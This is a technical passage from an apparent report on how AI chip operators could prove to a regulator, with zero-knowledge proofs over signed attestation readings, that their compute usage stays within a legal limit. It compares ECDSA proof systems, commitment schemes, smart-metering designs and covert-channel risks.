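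NVIDIA's GPUs use the same protocol. On the Hopper generation, the driver requests signed SPDM measurements from a processor on the GPU, according to a developer who traced the process (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). In late 2024, support was "effectively just Hopper", according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*). By June 2026, Intel listed the H100 and the newer B200 as GPUs its attestation service could check (Intel, 2026).

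The GPUs probably also use P-384 and SHA-384, but this is an inference from the networking parts. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies the lack of public specifications as an obstacle to studying the system. Anyone with one of these GPUs could check by reading the key type in its certificate. Accelerators from AMD and Google may use other algorithms. SPDM lets the two sides negotiate the algorithms, so even chips that share the protocol could need different proof circuits.

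An SPDM report consists of numbered measurement blocks. Most hold digests of firmware, but NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes one that holds a plain 32-bit number recording the status of debugging permissions. A counter reading could go in a block like this, but it would need 64 bits, because a 32-bit counter in the worked example's units would overflow after about 50 days at full speed.

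The statement to be proved also requires each signed message to contain a time. SPDM reports instead contain a nonce, a random number that the requester sends and the chip signs as part of the report. The regulator could publish one nonce at the start of the reporting period and another at the end, and the circuit would check that each reading contains the right one. This stops the operator from using an old end reading, but the operator could still take the start reading a week late, when the counter is already higher, and so hide a week's work. To prevent that, the regulator would have to demand a commitment to all the signed reports within minutes of publishing each nonce.

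### The ECDSA equation

ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, uses a curve whose points have coordinates in a field of $q$ elements. For P-256, the curve that phones use, $q$ is a 256-bit prime, and for P-384 it is a 384-bit prime. The number of points on the curve is also a prime, $\ell$, of about the same size. The private key is a number $d$, and the public key is the point $Q = dG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve.

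To sign a message with digest $e$, the chip picks a random number $k$ and computes the point $R = kG$. The signature is a pair of numbers, by convention called $r$ and $s$ (here $r$ is not a blinding factor and $s$ is not the slack):

$$r = x(R) \bmod \ell, \qquad s = k^{-1}(e + rd) \bmod \ell,$$

where $x(R)$ is the first coordinate of $R$. The checker, who knows neither $k$ nor $d$, computes

$$R' = \frac{e}{s}\,G + \frac{r}{s}\,Q$$

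and accepts if $x(R') \bmod \ell = r$. The check works because $Q = dG$, so the right-hand side equals $\frac{e + rd}{s}G$, which is $kG$.

Most of the work lies in computing multiples of points. A program builds up a multiple by doubling and adding: $13Q$ is $8Q + 4Q + Q$, for instance. With 256-bit multipliers, this takes about 256 doublings, which the two multiples can share, and up to 256 additions. To add the points $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the program finds the slope $\lambda$ of the line through them and then the coordinates of the sum:

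$$\lambda(x_2 - x_1) = y_2 - y_1, \qquad x_3 = \lambda^2 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_3 = \lambda(x_1 - x_3) - y_1.$$

The operator can supply $\lambda$ to the proof circuit as a secret value, and the circuit can use the first equation to check it without dividing. Each addition then takes three multiplications, and each doubling takes four. The point arithmetic for one signature takes nearly 2,000 multiplications in the field of $q$ elements.

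*Adding privacy to legacy protocols with zero-knowledge proofs*, by gtank, describes an early P-256 circuit with only about 17,000 constraints in total, fewer than the 25,400 multiplications that Bünz and colleagues needed for a single SHA-256 hash. But this count holds only if the proof system works in the curve's own field.

### Arithmetic in the wrong field

Most fast proof systems use their own prime $p$, chosen for speed, so a circuit in that field has to emulate arithmetic modulo $q$. To show that $ab = c$ modulo $q$, the operator supplies a quotient $t$, and the circuit checks that $ab = tq + c$ as whole numbers. A single equation in the field can't check this, because it only tests equality modulo $p$. With $q = 13$, $p = 17$, $a = 7$ and $b = 8$, the product is 56 and the correct remainder is 4, since $56 = 4 \times 13 + 4$. But a cheating operator could claim a quotient of 0 and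 a remainder of 5, because 56 and 5 are equal modulo 17.

The circuit therefore splits each 256-bit number into pieces, say three of 86 bits, so that no product of pieces wraps around at $p$. With three pieces, one multiplication becomes nine. The circuit also has to add the partial products column by column with carries, and range-check the carries and every piece of the quotient and remainder. These checks cover several hundred bits per multiplication. Frigo and shelat's original paper, *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), puts the overhead of emulation at 40 to 100 times.

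The older tools were correspondingly slow. Frigo and shelat report that circom-ECDSA, a widely known circuit, takes 140 seconds per signature on a single core and needs 973 megabytes of parameters from a trusted setup. At that rate, the example's 20,000 signatures would take 32 days of computation, longer than the reporting period.

One solution is to choose the proof system's field to match the signature. The proofs that gtank describes use Bulletproofs with commitments on a second elliptic curve that has exactly $q$ points, so the circuit can do P-256 arithmetic directly. Frigo and shelat also work in the field of $q$ elements, but without a second curve.

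### Frigo and shelat's proof system

Their system, which others call Longfellow, combines two older techniques, sumcheck and Ligero.

Sumcheck lets the operator convince the regulator of the sum of a polynomial over many inputs, while the regulator evaluates the polynomial only once. Suppose the operator claims that $g(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy$ adds up to 12 over the four inputs in which $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The operator first adds over $y$ alone and sends the result, $2 + 8x$. The regulator checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12. It then picks a random $x$, say 5, where the polynomial equals 42. To show that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 42$, the operator sends $g(5, y) = 16 + 10y$, and the regulator checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 16 and 26, add up to 42. The regulator then picks a random $y$ and checks this last polynomial against $g$ itself. An operator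 who lied about the 12 would have to send a wrong polynomial at some step, and a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at very few points, so the random choices would probably expose the lie.

Frigo and shelat arrange the circuit in layers, so that each value is a sum of products of values in the layer below. Sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below, until the only claim left is about the operator's secret inputs. The operator commits only to those inputs and to data about the sumcheck messages. For an ECDSA check, this is about 50 times fewer values than in many comparable systems, where the operator must commit to every intermediate value in the circuit.

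Plain sumcheck messages would leak information about the secrets, so the operator commits to a list of random numbers in advance and masks each message by adding one of these numbers to it. At the end, the operator uses Ligero to prove that the unmasked messages would pass the regulator's checks.

Ligero needs only a hash function. The operator writes its secret values in a table and lengthens each row with a Reed-Solomon code, which treats the row as values of a polynomial and appends more values of the same polynomial. For example, the row $(3, 5)$ lies on the line $3 + 2x$ and becomes $(3, 5, 7, 9)$. If someone changes either original number, at least three of the four encoded numbers change, so a few spot checks are likely to expose a discrepancy. The operator commits to the columns by hashing them. The regulator asks for a random combination of the rows, then has the operator reveal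 some random columns and checks that they agree with the combination.

Encoding long rows quickly requires a number-theoretic transform, the finite-field version of the fast Fourier transform. Because it works by repeated halving, it requires a field with an element $\omega$ that satisfies $\omega^N = 1$ for a large power of two $N$, with no smaller positive power of $\omega$ equal to 1. Such an element exists only if $N$ divides the field's size minus one. P-256's field has size $q$, and designers had avoided it because $q - 1$ is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Frigo and shelat use a larger field of $q^2$ elements, made of pairs of numbers in the way that complex numbers are pairs of real ones. Its size minus one, $q^2 - 1$, is divisible by $2^{97}$, which is more than enough for the transforms they need, of length $2^{10}$ to $2^{30}$.

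SHA-256 is a poor fit for the same field because it manipulates individual bits. Frigo and shelat put the hashing in a separate circuit over a field of $2^{128}$ elements, where addition is the bitwise "exclusive or" that SHA-256 uses constantly. The digest computed in one circuit must equal the digest checked in the other, but the circuits share no arithmetic in which to compare them.

A message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a key, can check that both circuits use the same digest. In outline, the operator commits to the digest used in each circuit, $x$ and $x'$, and to a secret number $a$. The regulator then picks a random $b$, and the circuits output the tags $(a + b)x$ and $(a + b)x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ differ, the tags can match for at most one choice of $b$, even if the operator uses a different $a$ in each circuit. Keeping $a$ secret prevents the tag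 from revealing the digest.

The original paper reported 60 milliseconds to prove one ECDSA signature and 1.2 seconds for a complete identity document on a phone. eid-privacy (2025) identifies the phone as a Pixel 6 and reports 1.17 seconds to make the proof and 0.68 seconds to check it. By January 2026, Frigo and shelat had measured the following times for ECDSA on an Apple M4 computer.

| Signatures in one proof | Time to make | Time to check |
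|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 ms | 10.3 ms |
| 2 | 26.5 ms | 16.0 ms |
| 3 | 38.3 ms | 23.4 ms |

The proof for a whole document, with two signatures and a 2,231-byte record to hash, is about 350 kilobytes. Its circuit has about 7.2 million values, only 600,000 of them in the P-256 field. Nearly all the rest are used to hash and read the document. Frigo and shelat have largely solved the problem of the signature equation, and hashing now requires the most computation.

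The system is also more mature than most. It has two separate open-source implementations and has had four independent security reviews. Mohnblatt identifies it as the basis of the private age check Google announced for its Wallet app in 2025. All of this experience concerns identity documents, and nobody appears to have tried the system on readings from accelerators.

### Other ways to prove an ECDSA signature

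Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) started from the same problem of hardware that can only sign with ECDSA. Their protocol, ZKAttest, needs no general circuit. It extends Schnorr's three-message method to show that a signature on a given message is valid under a committed public key. This hides the signer but reveals the message. A usage proof has to hide the message, and it doesn't need to hide the signer because the registry already lists every chip's public key. ZKAttest would help an operator who wanted to conceal which chips had reported, but the readings would need other protection.

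Crescent, a system from Microsoft, makes short proofs quickly after a long preparation for each credential. eid-privacy reports 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes of data to prepare a mobile driving licence on a workstation. A phone owner does this once and then shows the licence many times. A counter reading changes every month, so the operator would have to repeat the preparation for every chip, which would take a similar amount of computation to circom-ECDSA.

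*Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026), the newest candidate, reports 92 milliseconds to make a proof for a 1,920-byte driving licence and 23 milliseconds to check it, on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The proof is 108 kilobytes, less than a third of the size Frigo and shelat give for a slightly longer document. Six months earlier, Kaviani and Setty (2025) had reported 212 milliseconds to make a proof for a licence of the same size.

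Vega makes proofs 5.4 times faster than Longfellow in this comparison, but much of the difference comes from spreading one proof over many processors. On a single thread, Vega does half as much work. An operator with thousands of proofs to make can keep every processor busy with either system, so the factor of two is more relevant. Vega also saves time by reusing work whenever someone presents the same licence again, which would be less useful to an operator.

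Kaviani and Setty criticise Longfellow's MAC because it needs a designated verifier and a purpose-built link between the circuits. With a designated verifier, only the party it was made for can rely on the proof, which would matter under a treaty in which several states want to check the same proof. Vega avoids the problem by using a single field throughout. Kaviani and Setty write that its methods for reading and hashing credentials also apply to any document in a fixed byte format that a trusted issuer has signed, which would include an SPDM report.

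### The bill for the example fleet

The 10,000 chips produce 20,000 signed readings a month. At the original 60 milliseconds each, proving the signatures takes 20 minutes of computation. At the 2026 figure of 16.7 milliseconds, it takes under six minutes. Hashing and reading the reports take additional time, and the chips probably use the larger algorithms, P-384 and SHA-384.

Nobody appears to have published timings for a P-384 circuit. EthSystems' *ZK Wrappers* lists SHA-384 among the hashes a proof can handle, and it lists ECDSA on P-256, P-521 and the Brainpool curves, but it leaves out P-384. Scaling up from P-256 gives a rough estimate. A 384-bit multiplier needs 1.5 times as many doublings and additions as a 256-bit one, and each multiplication of 384-bit numbers takes about $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as long. The signature check should therefore take about 3.4 times as long as for P-256,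 or about 56 milliseconds.

Frigo and shelat's trick for fast encoding also survives the change. The prime for P-384 is

$$q = 2^{384} - 2^{128} - 2^{96} + 2^{32} - 1,$$

so $q + 1$ is divisible by $2^{32}$ and $q - 1$ by 2. In the field of pairs, transforms of length up to $2^{33}$ are therefore possible, and the longest that Frigo and shelat mention is $2^{30}$.

SHA-384 works on 128-byte blocks, twice the size of SHA-256's, with words twice as long and 80 rounds instead of 64. A block should therefore take about 2.5 times as long to prove. Frigo and shelat measured 5.3 milliseconds for a single block of SHA-256 and about 4 milliseconds per block for long messages, so SHA-384 would probably take about 13 and 10 milliseconds respectively.

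The number of blocks depends on what the chip signs. SPDM allows a request for a single measurement, and a signed exchange containing only a counter would take about 100 bytes, which fits in one SHA-384 block. A report that included all the firmware measurements could be as long as an identity document. The table combines these estimates for 20,000 readings on one processor thread, assuming the hash timings come from a machine like the M4.

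| Signed message | P-256 and SHA-256 | P-384 and SHA-384 |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 bytes | 9 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 2,231 bytes | 53 minutes | 79 minutes |

These figures leave out the work of finding the counter in the report, which is small if the counter is always at the same position, and of checking certificates, which the registry could make unnecessary. Even if the estimates are too low by a factor of ten, the slowest case would take 13 hours on one thread, or about 12 minutes on a server with 64 cores. Identity systems have to answer within a second on a phone, but an operator with 10,000 accelerators and a monthly deadline has far more time and computing power. The objection that signature checks need too much computation for a proof circuit is therefore now weak at this scale.

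### Combining twenty thousand checks

If the operator made a separate proof for each reading, and each were the size of an identity proof (350 kilobytes), the regulator would receive 7 gigabytes. Checking the P-256 signatures alone would take about three and a half minutes. A national authority could manage that, but the separate proofs also have to feed into one total.

Proving several readings together takes less work than proving each one separately. In the M4 measurements, each signature after the first adds only about 11 milliseconds. But a single proof for the whole fleet would be very large, and Frigo and shelat claim an advantage for their method only up to about 20 million secret values, so the operator would do better to divide the fleet into batches.

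The Pedersen commitments from the previous section can join the batches. A circuit that works in a curve's own field can compute $vG + rH$ on that curve with about as much work as another signature check. Each batch proof would output a commitment to its chips' combined usage. The regulator would add up the commitments, subtract the sum from $L \cdot G$, and ask for one range proof on the slack.

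Recursion makes the final proof smaller. The operator builds a circuit that checks other proofs, so one proof can cover a hundred others, and a second-layer proof can cover a hundred of those. The added computation comes from running the regulator's checks inside a circuit. For a Ligero proof, these checks involve a lot of hashing, which makes Longfellow an awkward base for recursion.

Folding avoids most of that cost by merging the statements before proving them. Take two constraints of the same form, $ab = c$ and $a'b' = c'$. For a random $x$,

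$$(a + xa')(b + xb') = c + x(ab' + a'b) + x^2c'.$$

The operator commits to the middle term, $ab' + a'b$, before it learns $x$. One check of the combined equation then replaces the two original checks, and the operator can merge a third constraint into the result. Kaviani and Setty use a more efficient relative of this method to merge the repeated blocks of SHA-256 within one credential. A fleet has much more repetition, because all 20,000 readings go through the same check. The operator would still have to commit to the secret values for every reading, so its work would grow with the fleet, but the final proof would cover only one merged reading. Nobody appears to have measured folding on such a workload.

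Each month's end reading is also the next month's start reading, so after the first month the operator could carry over its commitments and prove only 10,000 new signatures each month.

Finally, the operator may be able to keep ECDSA out of the circuit while using the same chips. The verification equation contains only the digest $e$, not the message. Identity systems hide the digest and signature because websites could use them to recognise a returning visitor, but a regulator with a registry already knows which chip is which. The operator could give the regulator each digest and its signature, and the regulator could check the equation on an ordinary computer. The circuit would only have to prove that the operator knows a report with that digest and that the report's reading is included in the total. This proof is still necessary because anyone can construct a digest and a signature that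 satisfy the equation without knowing a message that hashes to the digest.

As with any digest of a usage figure, the report must also contain a random value to keep the reading hidden. Under SPDM, the chip adds its own nonce to the report, which meets this need. For 100-byte messages, the operator's work would fall from 23 minutes to under five, all spent on SHA-384.

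## The case for having the chip commit to its counter

If the chip signed a commitment that hides its counter reading, the regulator could check the signature outside the proof. Only the committed numbers would still need a proof.

Cryptographers worked out this idea for electricity meters. A smart meter records consumption every half hour or so, which lets the supplier charge more at peak times but also reveals when a household wakes, cooks and goes on holiday. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) proposed that the meter sign a commitment to each reading and give the household the readings and blinding factors. The household calculates its own bill, and the supplier checks the signatures and the arithmetic without seeing the readings. Like the operator, the household wants privacy but has a motive to under-report.

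Rial and Danezis deliberately limited the meter's functions. A meter that only certifies readings doesn't need to be replaced or recertified when tariffs change. An accelerator that only commits to its counter would have the same advantage if legislators later changed the limit or the reporting period.

It matters that the meter, or the chip, signs the commitment, because the signature ties it to the device that did the counting. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026), a design for trading electricity between neighbours, instead has the market's operator commit to the quantities. A mismatch with the published commitment then shows that the operator's records are inconsistent, but not which figure matches the electricity delivered.

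### Signing a hash of the reading

The simpler variant uses a salted hash, meaning a hash of the reading together with a random blinding factor. At the end of the month, it would work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes a nonce, and the operator passes it to every chip.
2. Chip $i$ reads its counter $E_i$, takes a 256-bit blinding factor $r_i$ and computes $c_i = \mathrm{Hash}(E_i, r_i)$.
3. The chip puts $c_i$ and the nonce in its attestation report and signs the report. It gives $E_i$ and $r_i$ to the operator separately.
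4. The operator sends all 10,000 signed reports to the regulator, who checks the signatures, certificates, nonces and firmware measurements.
5. The operator proves that it knows readings and blinding factors that hash to the signed values, and that the usage they imply is within the limit.

The regulator already has the commitments to the start readings, because they are last month's end readings.

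This variant may need only new firmware. The chip can already hash data and generate random numbers, since it needs both for signing, and the commitment would be one more digest in its SPDM report.

The proof circuit no longer has to check 20,000 signatures or read and hash whole reports. It still has to do the range checks, the sum and 20,000 short hashes. A reading and its blinding factor fit in one block of SHA-256, so the fleet's hashes would take about 500 million constraints. Frigo and shelat measured 5.3 milliseconds for a single block. At that rate, the operator would need just under two minutes for the hashes on one processor thread, or a little over four minutes with SHA-384.

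For short reports, a signed commitment is hardly better than giving the regulator each report's digest and signature, which would leave hashing that takes under five minutes to prove. But if the reports were as long as an identity document, proving the hashing would take about an hour. With a signed commitment, the report's length doesn't affect the proof, and the regulator can read the firmware measurements directly.

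### Signing a Pedersen commitment

In the other variant, the chip computes $C_i = E_iG + r_iH$ and signs it. The regulator combines the signed commitments into a single commitment to the fleet's usage, so the proof doesn't have to cover any hashes. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving that a language model computed its output correctly, also uses an elliptic-curve commitment to keep SHA-256 outside the circuit.

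*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2011) describes such a protocol in detail. The meter sends its readings, blinding factors, commitments and a signature towards the supplier. A small device in the home intercepts the message, removes the readings and blinding factors, and forwards the rest with the bill. The supplier doesn't have to trust this device, because a wrong bill would not match the signed commitments. In a data centre, the operator's own software could do the same job.

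The supplier in this protocol multiplies each commitment by the price of electricity at that time before adding it to the others. A regulator could use the same step for a fleet with different chip models. If the counters recorded clock cycles, the regulator would multiply each commitment by that chip's peak FLOP per cycle, and the sum would be an upper bound on the fleet's total FLOP.

Jawurek and colleagues say that their protocol needs no new meter hardware and only small software changes, although the meter's security module must compute Pedersen commitments. They point out that the commitments can use the same elliptic curve as the meter's ECDSA signatures. An accelerator's signing hardware can multiply the fixed point $G$, but it might not accept another point such as $H$. A processor on the chip could then do that multiplication in software, which would be slower but fast enough for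 one commitment a month.

The operator may need only one range proof, for the slack. Earlier sections bounded each chip's usage separately to prevent negative numbers and wrap-around. Here the chip's signature guarantees that each committed reading is a genuine counter value. If the counter has 64 bits, the sum of 10,000 differences stays below $2^{78}$, far too small to wrap around. A difference could still be negative if a counter reset during the month. To rule this out, the chip could include a public count of resets in its signed report, and the regulator could assign the maximum usage, $M$, to any chip whose reset count had changed. If the regulator did not trust the reset count, the operator would have to supply a range proof for every chip.

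The table applies these arrangements to the worked example. It scales up the published range-proof timings by 3.4 to allow for P-384.

| Task | In-circuit verification | Signed hash | Signed Pedersen commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 20,000 signatures | In the circuit | In the open | In the open |
| Hash the signed reports | In the circuit | In the open | In the open |
| Open the commitments | None to open | In the circuit | Not needed |
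| Add up the usage | In the circuit | In the circuit | In the open |
| Compare the total with $L$ | In the circuit | In the circuit | One range proof |
| Operator's time, one thread | 23 to 79 minutes | 2 to 4 minutes | 0.04 seconds, or about 8 minutes with a range proof for every chip |

All of these times are acceptable for a monthly report. The stronger argument for Pedersen commitments is that the regulator would need to trust far less code. An error in a large proof circuit can lead the regulator to accept a false total. With Pedersen commitments, the regulator could do almost all of the check with standard signature software and point addition.

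An operator willing to disclose its total wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof. It would reveal the total and the sum of the blinding factors, and the regulator would check that they open the summed commitment. Rial and Danezis use this method for simple tariffs, where the supplier has to know the bill anyway. *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* proves that the combined blinding factor reveals no more about the individual factors than the bill reveals about the individual readings.

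Rules that need more than addition, such as a levy whose rate rises with usage, would again require a general proof circuit. Opening a Pedersen commitment inside that circuit can also take few constraints. *Citadel* (2023), an identity system for the Dusk blockchain, needs 527 per commitment, about a fiftieth of the number for a block of SHA-256. But such low counts require a curve that suits the proof system, and an accelerator has no other reason to support one.

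### Who chooses the blinding factor

The operator needs every blinding factor to make its proof, but its privacy depends on where the factors come from and who else can get them.

The simplest option is for the chip to pick each factor at random, as the meter does in Jawurek and colleagues' protocol. The operator then has to trust the chip's random number generator. Rial and Danezis warn that a meter supplier could choose the generator's seed and later work out every factor. An accelerator manufacturer could likewise keep the seeds, and its home government could use them to open a rival state's commitments.

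A chip that picks its own factors could also use them as a covert channel, hiding a message inside legitimate data. Malicious firmware could try one factor after another until the first 20 bits of the commitment match 20 bits of an encrypted secret. This takes about a million attempts on average, but each attempt needs only one point addition, because raising $r_i$ by 1 adds $H$ to the commitment. The operator would see an ordinary commitment that opens correctly. Ten thousand reports a month could leak 25 kilobytes, far too little for a model's weights but enough for several hundred encryption keys.

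If the operator chooses the factor $r_i$, it can recompute the commitment and confirm that the chip could not have hidden anything in it. This is no less secure for the regulator, because choosing $r_i$ doesn't help the operator open the commitment as a different reading. But the factor has to reach the chip, normally through the host computer, where an intruder could copy it.

In *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), Microsoft's guide for meter manufacturers, the meter instead derives the factors pseudorandomly from a stored secret 20-byte key and the time of the reading. The customer either enters the key or gets it from the meter, for instance by reading its display. The customer's device can then recompute every factor and commitment, so the meter sends only encrypted readings and one signature for a whole batch. An operator using this method would store one key per chip and could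 still check the chip's work. But anyone who stole the key could open all of that chip's past and future commitments.

Controlling the blinding factors still leaves a covert channel in the signature. Every ECDSA signature uses a random number $k$, which the operator never sees. The signing equation can be rearranged as

$$k = \frac{e + rd}{s},$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the two halves of the signature, $e$ is the digest and $d$ is the chip's private key. If the manufacturer kept a copy of $d$, the chip could use an encrypted message as $k$, and whoever held the copy could read it. On P-384, each signature could carry almost 48 bytes, or about 480 kilobytes a month for the fleet. A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message would close this channel, but ECDSA isn't one.

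For customers who suspect that the meter is colluding with the supplier, Rial and Danezis have the meter sign the plain readings, while the customer makes the commitments and proves possession of the signatures. This means proving more signatures, and for an accelerator it would again require verifying them in-circuit. But the regulator sees nothing that the chip produced, so the chip can't hide a message in its signatures or commitments. On-chip commitments lack this protection, so they are better suited to a domestic law, where the operator already trusts the manufacturer, than to a treaty whose parties suspect each other's chips.

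### Lost and repeated factors

An operator who lost the blinding factor for a single reading could not open the fleet's summed commitment, and therefore could not make the range proof. With signed hashes instead, the operator couldn't show that the reading matched its digest. The operator could recover the factor from the chip only if the chip had kept it or could derive it from a stored key.

If the factor was permanently lost, the regulator could leave out that chip's commitments and count it as having done $M$ units of work, the most it could have done. The average chip in the example did $8 \times 10^8$ units, so using $M$ instead would add about $1.8 \times 10^9$ units to the total. The slack would cover 1,116 such chips. An operator would gain nothing by pretending to lose a factor, because $M$ is never less than the chip's real usage. Each end reading is also the next month's start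 reading, so one lost factor would usually mean counting $M$ for that chip in two successive months.

Reusing a factor reveals more with Pedersen commitments than with hashes. Subtracting two Pedersen commitments that share a factor leaves $(E_i - E_j)G$, and an ordinary computer can find the difference between the readings by searching. A chip that uses the same factor at the start and end of the month therefore reveals its usage. Different chips would share factors if the whole fleet had one key and derived factors only from that key and the time, so each chip needs its own key or must mix in its serial number. With hashes, a repeated factor reveals only whether two readings are equal, which could still show that a chip was idle all month.

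### Fleet size and chip identity

A regulator that checks signatures outside the proof sees how many chips report and which keys they use. In the example, it would learn that the fleet has 10,000 chips and could do at most $2.592 \times 10^{13}$ units of work in a month. It could also track each chip as it failed or moved to another operator. A national regulator with a complete registry would already know most of this, but a rival state might find it more valuable than the total work done, which is a reason to verify the signatures inside the circuit.

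Pseudonymous keys would hide the chips' identities. Each chip would sign with a temporary key whose certificate showed only that it belonged to some registered chip. The start and end readings must come from the same chip, so the key has to last a whole reporting period. When the chip changes keys, it could commit to the same reading twice, with different blinding factors, and sign one commitment with the old key and the other with the new one. The regulator couldn't link the two keys, but it would still see 10,000 keys and would find it harder to notice a missing chip.

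Dummy entries that commit to zero usage would hide the number of chips. With 16,384 entries, the regulator would learn only that the fleet's monthly capacity was no more than about $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ units. But because dummies look like real chips, the operator could cheat by having one commit to negative usage, which would cancel real work, or by substituting one for a real chip. A range proof for every entry would rule out negative usage. To prevent substitution, both sides would need to trust whoever issued the dummy keys.

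A server-level device could also add up the readings of several chips and sign one commitment for all of them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealed enclosures with a "guarantee processor", a separate processor that checks how the AI chip is used, and say that one such processor could manage several chips. With eight chips to a server, the regulator would see 1,250 keys instead of 10,000. If the operator used a standard server, the regulator could easily estimate the number of chips by multiplying the number of keys by eight, so combining the readings would hide the activity of individual chips better than the size of the fleet.

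### Trusting the new function

On-chip commitments need new firmware, and possibly new silicon, that the regulator trusts to commit to the true counter value and the operator trusts to leak nothing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that security features built into AI chips could offer the most transparency into how the chips are used. They also warn of unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers and insecure chips that may need replacing. Replacing chips would remove the main advantage of the signed hash, which is that it might work on chips already in use.

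Cankaya is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and advises researchers to give low priority to accelerators that two rival states could both trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. Researchers have also shown that someone in the factory can sabotage a chip without adding components, by changing the impurities in its silicon in a way that microscopes can hardly detect.

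That objection applies to any scheme that relies on the chip's own counter, including in-circuit verification. On-chip commitments add to the problem because the operator must show the regulator data the chip produced.

### Published designs for AI hardware

No published design appears to have an accelerator sign a commitment to its own usage counter for a later zero-knowledge proof. Cankaya's design comes close. The regulator's devices tap the network cables around a group of AI servers, hash the traffic, sign the hashes and send only those out of the building. The regulator can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them, which the operator supplies inside an isolated checking facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback if they mature.

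Cankaya's taps deal with covert channels much as an operator-chosen blinding factor does. The operator recomputes every hash to check that the tap sent nothing else, and the taps send no timestamps because their last digits could contain a message. A device can still leak one bit by deliberately failing, so Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum fault rate. The taps record traffic rather than operations because Cankaya expects a total such as training FLOP to be too coarse to reveal covert AI development.

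In one version of Baker and colleagues' proposal, each chip stores traces of its own activity in an on-chip log for later confidential analysis. The log could include a usage counter, but how to build software that verifies a workload from such a log is still an open research problem.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking bills for language models, which usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. The provider commits to the evidence for each charge in a signed receipt, and makes a proof only when an auditor asks for one. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. An operator could save work in the same way if the regulator audited only some months. But in the billing system the provider's own software makes the commitment, so the proof must also show that the model processed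 the tokens. Du and colleagues offer signed statements from trusted hardware as an alternative to that proof.

The patent *Privacy-preserving metering with low overhead* comes closest to metering computation with signed commitments. It describes a meter that sends encrypted readings and a signature on commitments to them, and it lists cloud computing, electricity and car insurance as possible uses. The meter is designed for billing customers without revealing their detailed usage, so a fleet operator would still have to add the range proof showing that usage stayed within a legal limit.

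## The case for signatures designed to be proved

A future accelerator could carry a second attestation key whose signatures take little computation to prove valid. The chip would keep its ECDSA key for ordinary attestation and use it once to certify the new public key, so the manufacturer's existing certificates would not have to change. The chip would then sign each counter reading with the second key and give the reading and signature to the operator, who would show the regulator only a proof. No published accelerator design appears to propose this. The candidate signatures come from blockchains and digital identity. They are either Schnorr signatures on a curve chosen to keep the proof circuit small or BBS signatures, which need no circuit.

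### Schnorr signatures on an embedded curve

A Schnorr signature is the three-message protocol used earlier for bit proofs, with the signed message added to the hash that produces the challenge. A chip with private key $d$ and public key $Q = dG$ picks a random $k$, computes $R = kG$, and then

$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(R, Q, m), \qquad z = k + cd \bmod \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the order of $G$. The signature is $(R, z)$, and the checker accepts if

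$$zG = R + cQ.$$

In the EdDSA variant, the chip derives $k$ by hashing a stored secret with the message, so a poor random number generator can't expose the private key.

This check needs much the same point arithmetic as ECDSA's. The saving comes from using an embedded curve, one whose coordinates are elements of the field in which the proof system already works. Baby Jubjub, the best-known example, fits a 254-bit field common in Ethereum applications. Its points satisfy

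$$168700\,x^2 + y^2 = 1 + 168696\,x^2y^2.$$

A single formula adds any two of the points used for signing, even equal ones, so the circuit has no special cases for a cheating operator to exploit. Each addition takes six constraints.

The multipliers have about 251 bits, so computing $cQ$ takes 251 doublings and 251 additions. Computing $zG$ takes only 251 additions, because $G$ is fixed and its doublings can be computed in advance. Including the constraints that check and apply each bit, the total is about 5,500 constraints before optimisation. The P-256 circuit that gtank describes has about 17,000 constraints in the curve's own field, and circom-ECDSA, which emulates the arithmetic in another field, has about 1.5 million.

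Hashing could cancel the gain, because standard EdDSA usually uses SHA-512, which would take far more constraints than all the point arithmetic. To keep the gain, the chip would also have to use a proof-friendly hash, which would take a few hundred constraints per signature.

Comparing constraint counts also overstates the time saved. On an embedded curve, the example's 20,000 signatures would take 110 million constraints, and proving them at circom-ECDSA's speed would take nearly three hours on one processor core. Frigo and shelat's system would prove the same number of P-256 signatures in under six minutes, because it already works in the P-256 field. The stronger argument for an embedded curve is that it would simplify the proof. The signatures, hashes, sum and range checks could all share one field, without a link between separate circuits. The operator could then use a general-purpose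 system with very short proofs, and the circuit could keep each chip's public key secret while checking that the registry contains it.

### Signing a reading with BBS

BBS is named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who described it in 2004 as part of a scheme that lets members of a group sign anonymously. The current specification, *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026), follows a shorter version of the signature from 2023. The older BBS+ adds another random number to each signature.

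The scheme uses a pairing, a function $h$ that takes a point from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, such that

$$h(aP, bP') = h(P, P')^{ab}.$$

A checker can use a pairing to compare products of multipliers without knowing the multipliers. In the specified version, both of the pairing's input groups come from the BLS12-381 curve.

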